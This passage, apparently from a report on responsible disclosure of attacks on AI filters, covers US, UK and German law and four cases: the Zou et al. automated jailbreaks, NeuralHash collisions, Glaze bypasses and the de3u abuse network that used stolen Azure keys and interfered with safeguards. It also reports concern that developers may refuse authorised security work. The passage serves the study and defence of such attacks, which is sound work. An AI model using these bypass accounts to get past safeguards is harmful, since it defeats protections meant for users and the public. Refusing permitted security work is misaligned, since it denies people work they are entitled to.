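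An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but Disclose.io points out that it is explicitly no defence under other laws. Comments on its renewal were due on 28 September 2026, and the next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. These exemptions cover only the act of bypassing. A separate part of section 1201 bans distributing tools designed primarily for bypassing, and the Office has no power to make exceptions to it.

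Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by supplying an "article", including a program or data, while believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. The maximum sentence is two years. The section covers a jailbreak only if it would help with an offence such as breaking into a computer, so a tool that only gets hate speech past a platform's filter would probably fall outside it. Other laws on assisting crime could still apply.

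Conferences want a frank discussion of misuse, but an author who writes that criminals will probably use the released code has recorded the belief that the section 3A offence requires. Authors should still be frank, but if they believe this, they should not give the code to strangers. Under their guidance, prosecutors also consider whether a tool has legitimate uses and whether the supplier checked who received it, so a documented restricted release is easier to defend than an open one.

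Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code covers making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to gain unlawful access to data or intercept it. In 2009, the country's Constitutional Court decided that a program qualifies only if its author intended it for crime and this purpose shows in the program itself. The potential for misuse is not enough. People who use malware for authorised tests also lack the necessary intent. The decision protects ordinary testing tools well, but it probably gives less protection to someone who posts a purely malicious program for anyone to download.

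Ministers in Britain and Germany have proposed reforms. In December 2025, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws. In Germany, a draft law of November 2024 would have permitted some access to computers to find and report flaws, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. Neither promise protects researchers until it becomes law. Even then, a defence for finding and reporting flaws might not cover supplying an attack tool.

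### Material that is illegal to possess

A researcher can test most filters by collecting examples of the forbidden content, trying to get them through, and saving the results. Doing this with images of child sexual abuse would be a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. The United States has no general exception for research. Britain allows a defence of "legitimate reason", but courts interpret it narrowly.

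The law therefore rules out several normal research steps. The team can't build a test set or ask an image generator for such pictures to see whether it refuses, because a successful test might produce an illegal image. It also can't show the image to reviewers or share it through a restricted repository. Longpre and colleagues note that image and video generators are particularly prone to this kind of failure, so the filters that most need outside testing are among the hardest to test legally.

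Researchers can still do some of the work through organisations authorised to handle the material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain provide approved companies with fingerprints of known images. A researcher can use lawful pictures to study how well a fingerprinting method works on altered images, then ask one of these organisations or a platform to confirm the result on its own systems.

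David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory took a similar approach in 2023, when he looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a very large public dataset of links to pictures. He used fingerprint checks to identify suspected images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm them. This method works for measuring how many illegal images a collection contains, but a researcher testing whether a model can generate new ones needs other permission.

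In November 2025, the British government proposed using the Crime and Policing Bill to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The bill also contained a new offence for AI tools designed to produce such images. These proposals would help approved testers while making it riskier for anyone else to write a tool for the purpose. That seems right, because the public would gain little from more people having one.

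A researcher who finds such an image by accident should stop testing, not copy or forward it, and contact a lawyer and an official hotline. American law has a narrow defence for people with fewer than three images who promptly destroy or report them, but it wouldn't cover a planned test. FLARE-AI, the reporting form by Longpre and colleagues, includes a question about this material at the first step and directs users who have found it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

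Text can also cause legal trouble. In Britain, it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, although academic research can be a reasonable excuse. A team testing a weapons filter should therefore keep only as much of the model's answers as it needs, and record why.

### Safe harbours and their gaps

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. OpenAI and Anthropic include versions of this promise in their disclosure policies, and in January 2026 HackerOne published a standard one for AI testing that companies can adopt. These promises are useful because a dispute over whether the research was authorised becomes a question of whether the researcher followed the rules.

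A company's promise not to sue researchers covers only the systems and methods it lists, and some companies leave out jailbreaks. The promise may depend on non-disclosure terms, so a researcher who publishes without permission could lose its protection. It also binds only the company that made it. A prosecutor can still bring a case, and so can another company if the researcher tries the same jailbreak on its model. The promise doesn't necessarily prevent an account ban, so researchers should look for an explicit commitment not to ban them.

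New state laws on AI don't fill these gaps. In August 2026, Disclose.io examined ten bills in seven US states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten imposes liability on security researchers or contains a safe harbour for good-faith research done with the help of an AI model. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks.

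Disclose.io worries that developers will respond to the laws by refusing more requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission to test the system, though it acknowledges that this is an inference. The bills that name cyberattacks apply to disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than ordinary research would cause. Models also refused such requests before most of these bills existed. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts, so it used an open-weight model. The laws may give developers another reason to keep such filters strict, but there is no evidence yet of how much effect they have.

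Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has granted, which excludes authorised tests. Disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition. It also proposes adding a sentence saying that the law doesn't require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. This would have little downside, and a developer's lawyers could cite it when someone asks why the model helps with security work. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 that could override the state laws, has no such provision.

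Both changes would mainly help people who use an AI model to test something else. Someone who attacks the model's own filter still needs permission from the model's developer. In voluntary draft guidance, the American standards agency NIST recommends that developers offer a safe harbour to outside safety researchers and support those they have vetted. Disclose.io asks developers to publish what "vetted" means, so that people without an institution can qualify. Until developers do, an independent researcher should ask, before testing, for written permission to run the tests and publish the results.

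## Four cases from discovery to aftermath

Few published attacks have a well-documented aftermath. These four cases, from 2021 to 2025, are among the better known. In two, academic researchers warned the developers before publishing. The other two involved a pseudonymous programmer and a criminal group, and are useful mainly for comparison.

### An attack that transferred between chatbots

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. The researchers developed the prompts on small open-weight models and then tried them on commercial chatbots. By trying several prompts for each harmful request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to Google's PaLM 2, nearly half to GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, and only 2.1% to Claude 2.

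Some of these figures may make the attack look more transferable than it was. One of the small models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspected that its resemblance to ChatGPT helped the attack work against OpenAI's models. But a person using the program could do better than the figures suggest. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them through.

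Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, though the paper doesn't record how much notice the companies had. The team then released the full method and the code. It left complete prompts out of the paper to limit harm, but the code can produce new ones.

Zou and colleagues defended full release by arguing that the techniques were simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They also pointed out that people were already sharing many handwritten jailbreaks. This last argument is the strongest, since those jailbreaks gave attackers another way to get much the same answers. The claim about other teams is weaker, because Zou and colleagues themselves describe earlier automated attempts that mostly failed, and Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to give this kind of argument no weight.

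The companies soon blocked the published examples, but the researchers could still produce new prompts that worked. Within a few months, other researchers had shown that a simple check for unnatural text caught the original attack, and still others had built versions that got past the check.

The attack became a standard test for new defences. One collection of papers on language-model security includes 376 that mention it, under 29 names. Zou went on to lead the development of Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated. Researchers used the code heavily, though much of that use was for the small improvements that Rando criticises.

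There is no well-documented case of criminals using the attack. This isn't very surprising, because running it takes some skill and computing power, while handwritten jailbreaks take neither. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) notes that attacks on language models have become more improvised and more dependent on people, partly because automated search is difficult. But someone who used the program privately on an open-weight model would leave no trace for outsiders to find.

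Full release was reasonable given what chatbots could do in 2023. But Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. Models now do, and the code can't be recalled. A team with a similar program today would have to decide afresh whether to release it.

### NeuralHash before its launch

In early August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. A function called NeuralHash computed the fingerprints. Apple planned to act only after an account had about 30 matches and an employee had looked at them.

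Less than two weeks later, a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar posted a working copy of NeuralHash, apparently without warning Apple. Schneier (2021) noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the function was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reports that within hours somebody claimed to have found a collision, meaning two different images with the same fingerprint. OSnews names Cory Cornelius as the user who produced one.

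A collision makes a harmless image look like a match, so someone could use one to try to get an innocent person reported or to waste reviewers' time. It doesn't help anyone hide an illegal image, which requires changing that image's fingerprint. Early tests that Schneier mentions suggested that some ordinary edits would do this. That is the more serious failure for a filter, but the collisions got most of the attention.

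Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, then found two pairs of different pictures that matched by chance. Apple had reported only three false matches in a test of 100 million images. The two results are compatible because Apple compared each image with a fixed list, while Roboflow looked for a match between any two pictures. A collection of n pictures contains about n²/2 pairs, so a million pictures make roughly 500 billion pairs, and a few chance matches are not very surprising.

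Apple replied that the function was never meant to be secret, that the system accounted for collisions, and that the extracted version was not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. To get someone flagged, attackers would need the secret list of fingerprints and more than 30 colliding images, and the reviewers would still see that the pictures were harmless.

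Weaver was probably right about false accusations. But a human reviewer can't catch an illegal image that no longer matches, because the image never reaches the reviewer.

Apple postponed the system on 3 September, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others. In December 2022 it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. In a letter the following year, it explained that scanning people's stored photos could create new openings for data thieves and lead to wider surveillance. Privacy groups and cryptographers had raised the surveillance objection before anyone posted the code, and Apple didn't cite the collisions as its reason. The release gave critics a timely, concrete example, but it is unknown whether it changed Apple's decision.

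The timing limited the harm because nobody relied on NeuralHash yet, and Green acknowledged that Apple could still change the function before launch. Changing it after launch would have required Apple to update people's phones and recompute every fingerprint on the list. Publishing the same code then, with no warning, would have been very hard to defend.

### Glaze and the images already online

Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that an AI model trained on it learns the wrong style. It isn't strictly a content filter, because it doesn't block or flag anything, but artists rely on it much as a platform relies on a filter. The dispute over attacks on Glaze is about the fact that nobody can repair the protection on a picture that is already online, a problem filters rarely have.

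Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Glaze* that artists they surveyed found the tool successful at disrupting imitation, and that 92% considered the changes to their work small. Early on, Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, wrote in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed the tool and was sharing its findings with the developers.

In June 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) described a larger test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. The researchers trained one model on protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals, then asked online workers which model's output was better or closer to the artist's style. If the protection had no effect, people would choose the model trained on protected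 pictures about 50% of the time. Perfect protection would bring this close to zero.

With the best bypass, the median was above 40% for all three tools. Even without a bypass, people chose the imitations from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%, and they attribute the difference to small changes in how they trained the model, which an artist can't control. The online workers weren't art experts, and most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part, though a few agreed that the bypass worked on their own styles.

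Hönig and colleagues privately told the makers of the tools before publication, and also released their code. The Glaze team thanked them and released version 2.1, which gave better protection against the attack. At first the team tested its own reconstruction of the attack and stressed how much the bypass damaged the pictures. After the researchers shared their code, the team added that the original attack produced better images than the reconstruction. The private report would have been more useful if it had included the code from the start.

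The two teams disagreed mainly about what an imperfect protection is worth. Hönig and colleagues argue that it can be worse than none, because artists may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The bypass used ordinary tools that were available before the protections came out, so forgers may have been using it all along. Artists can apply a new version of a protection to old pictures, but copies with the earlier protection may survive in archives or a forger's collection.

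The Glaze team replied that antivirus programs and spam filters are valuable even though attackers sometimes beat them. Artists suffer real harm every day, the team said, and most understand that they will need to keep updating their protection. The Glaze website also warns that the tool is not a permanent solution and that a future method could expose protected art.

The comparison with spam filters works only for new pictures. An updated spam filter checks every message that arrives from then on, but an updated Glaze does nothing for copies already downloaded. This also weakens the usual case for an embargo, because if no repair can reach the old pictures, each week of silence means more pictures are posted with protection that fails.

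Publication still does harm, because forgers learn from it that the old pictures are vulnerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that artists have posted a million protected pictures and will post another 500,000 over the next year. If a warning leads them to keep a fifth of the new pictures offline, and each picture online has a 1% chance of being used for imitation, the warning prevents 1,000 cases. Publication would cause 2,000 cases if it raised the risk for the old pictures by 0.2 percentage points, but only 500 if it raised the risk by 0.05 points, and then the warning would prevent more cases than publication caused.

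Whether publishing the paper was justified depends on how many forgers would have failed without it. Probably few would have, because the tools were so ordinary, so the warning seems justified. The public code is harder to justify as a warning because artists had no use for it, but withholding it would have done little to protect them once the paper had described such simple steps.

Secrecy about the defence was also part of the problem. The Glaze team keeps its source code private to make targeted attacks harder, so Hönig and colleagues had to test the finished program without seeing its code. The secrecy may have slowed some attackers, but it also delayed independent checks of a tool that many artists trusted.

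In August 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detects protective changes in pictures and removes them. Its best-known result is 99.98% accuracy in detecting pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool from the Glaze team. That figure does not measure its success against Glaze. The researchers described LightShed as a warning that artists need better protection. Shawn Shan, who worked on both Glaze and Nightshade, saw such protective tools as a deterrent that makes unlicensed copying more troublesome.

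Both can be right, because the tools are used against different opponents. A deterrent may work on an AI company that collects millions of pictures and wants to avoid extra trouble, but it does much less against a forger who has chosen one artist. Artists had already received a clear public warning before LightShed appeared, so a second one added less. A new bypass that works automatically on large collections could still help copiers considerably.

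### De3u and the trade in stolen accounts

De3u was software for making images with OpenAI's DALL·E through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that people were generating banned images with API keys stolen from several customers. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer's software. The complaint alleges that they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

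Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at different levels of service and price, and users who made the images. De3u's simple interface let users make images without writing code. A second program passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. Microsoft also alleges that de3u interfered with one of the service's safeguards and helped people work out how to get past others.

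Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a federal judge let the company seize a website used in the scheme. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports signs that the group had also targeted other AI providers, including Anthropic and Google's cloud service.

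Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* calls the operation "AI-abuse-as-a-service" and says the company cut off the group's income. As in the Fable 5 episode, most of the details come from the company involved. The complaint contains allegations, and an early order to seize a website does not establish that they are true.

The case shows that getting past a filter can be just one part of an abuse business. The stolen keys gave users access they didn't have to pay for and hid them behind someone else's account. Three of the people in the complaint apparently used the service without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so free or cheap access may have been enough to attract them. A team judging how much its tool would help attackers should therefore ask what else attackers need. A jailbreak is less useful than it looks in a test if every attempt puts a paid account at risk,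 but a supply of stolen accounts removes that obstacle.

The case shows much less about published research. Microsoft didn't attribute any of the methods to a research paper when it described the scheme, and the group wrote and distributed its own software. Some members may still have read research. The case does fit Litvak's finding about ordinary hacking tools, since a packaged program brought in people who could not have built one.

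One of Microsoft's legal claims could matter to researchers. The company argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work, and that the defendants broke section 1201 of US copyright law partly by getting around the filters. The case also involves stolen keys, which makes it very different from a researcher typing prompts into their own account. But if a court accepted the filter argument alone, ordinary jailbreak testing would become riskier in the United States.

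### The four cases compared

| Case | What the attack made possible | Who had a warning | What became public | Could the defence be updated? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Harmful answers from several chatbots | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Method and code | Partly for hosted models; not for open-weight copies already downloaded | Blocks on the published examples, and heavy use in research |
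| NeuralHash, 2021 | False matches, and probably missed ones | Apparently nobody | A working copy of the function, then colliding images | Yes, since it had not launched | Apple postponed the system and later dropped it |
| Hönig and colleagues, 2024 | Imitation of protected artists | The makers of the protection tools | Method and code | Only for new pictures | Glaze 2.1, and a continuing dispute |
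| De3u, 2024 | Banned images made through stolen accounts | Nobody | The software, from its makers | Yes; Microsoft could cancel keys and change its filters | A website seizure and a lawsuit |

After both academic releases, the developers' first repair targeted the published attack and left the general weakness in place. Advance notice gave them time to prepare this repair but could not ensure a lasting one.

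### What authors can do after release

Authors can't take back a published tool, but they still have some influence over what happens next. They should answer defenders quickly, send them whatever they need to repeat the attack, and test the repair. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0, which came out after their study, and found that it didn't stop their attack either. A dated note beside the code, listing the versions that the attack defeats, helps defenders avoid relying on an old result. If only the published examples have stopped working, authors should include that in the note, because readers may otherwise assume that the weakness is gone.

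Maintaining the code needs more thought. Fixing an error that prevents others from reproducing the results is fairly harmless. But adding a simple interface or a beginner's guide lets people use the tool who couldn't before, and adapting it to a vendor's new filter creates a new attack. Authors should treat either change as a new release and assess it again. If it creates a new attack, they should also notify the vendor again. They should be wary of strangers who ask for help getting the code to work on a live product.

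An author may later learn that the attack works on another company's model. The author should tell that company privately, even though the code is public, because the company may not know it is affected. If the company has no clear way to receive such reports, CERT/CC may have to contact it.

If people start abusing the tool, the authors should tell the vendor what they have seen and consider taking down the parts that are easiest to use, such as working inputs or a packaged program. Copies will survive, but some attackers may not look for them, and honest users can still ask for the material. A doctoral student may not have time for this after graduating, so the team should agree before release on who will look after the code and for how long.

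### Why cases can't settle the question of cause

We can't know what would have happened without the release in any of these cases. Attackers had other jailbreaks in 2023, Apple already faced strong opposition, and forgers already had the tools to defeat Glaze. Apple's decision came about two weeks after the NeuralHash code appeared, but it also followed weeks of protest, so we can't separate their effects by timing alone.

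These four cases are also a biased sample, because they became well known through a public argument or a lawsuit. The sample would miss a vendor that quietly repaired its filter after a private report, or a criminal who downloaded a published tool and was never caught. Adding other famous cases would leave the same gaps.

Vendors could do better with records that only they hold. A company could count attempts to use a technique before and after publication, and compare attacks released with code against similar ones released without it. It would have to allow for better detection after publication, because it would also learn from the publication what to look for. It would miss attempts on open-weight models, which run on other people's computers.
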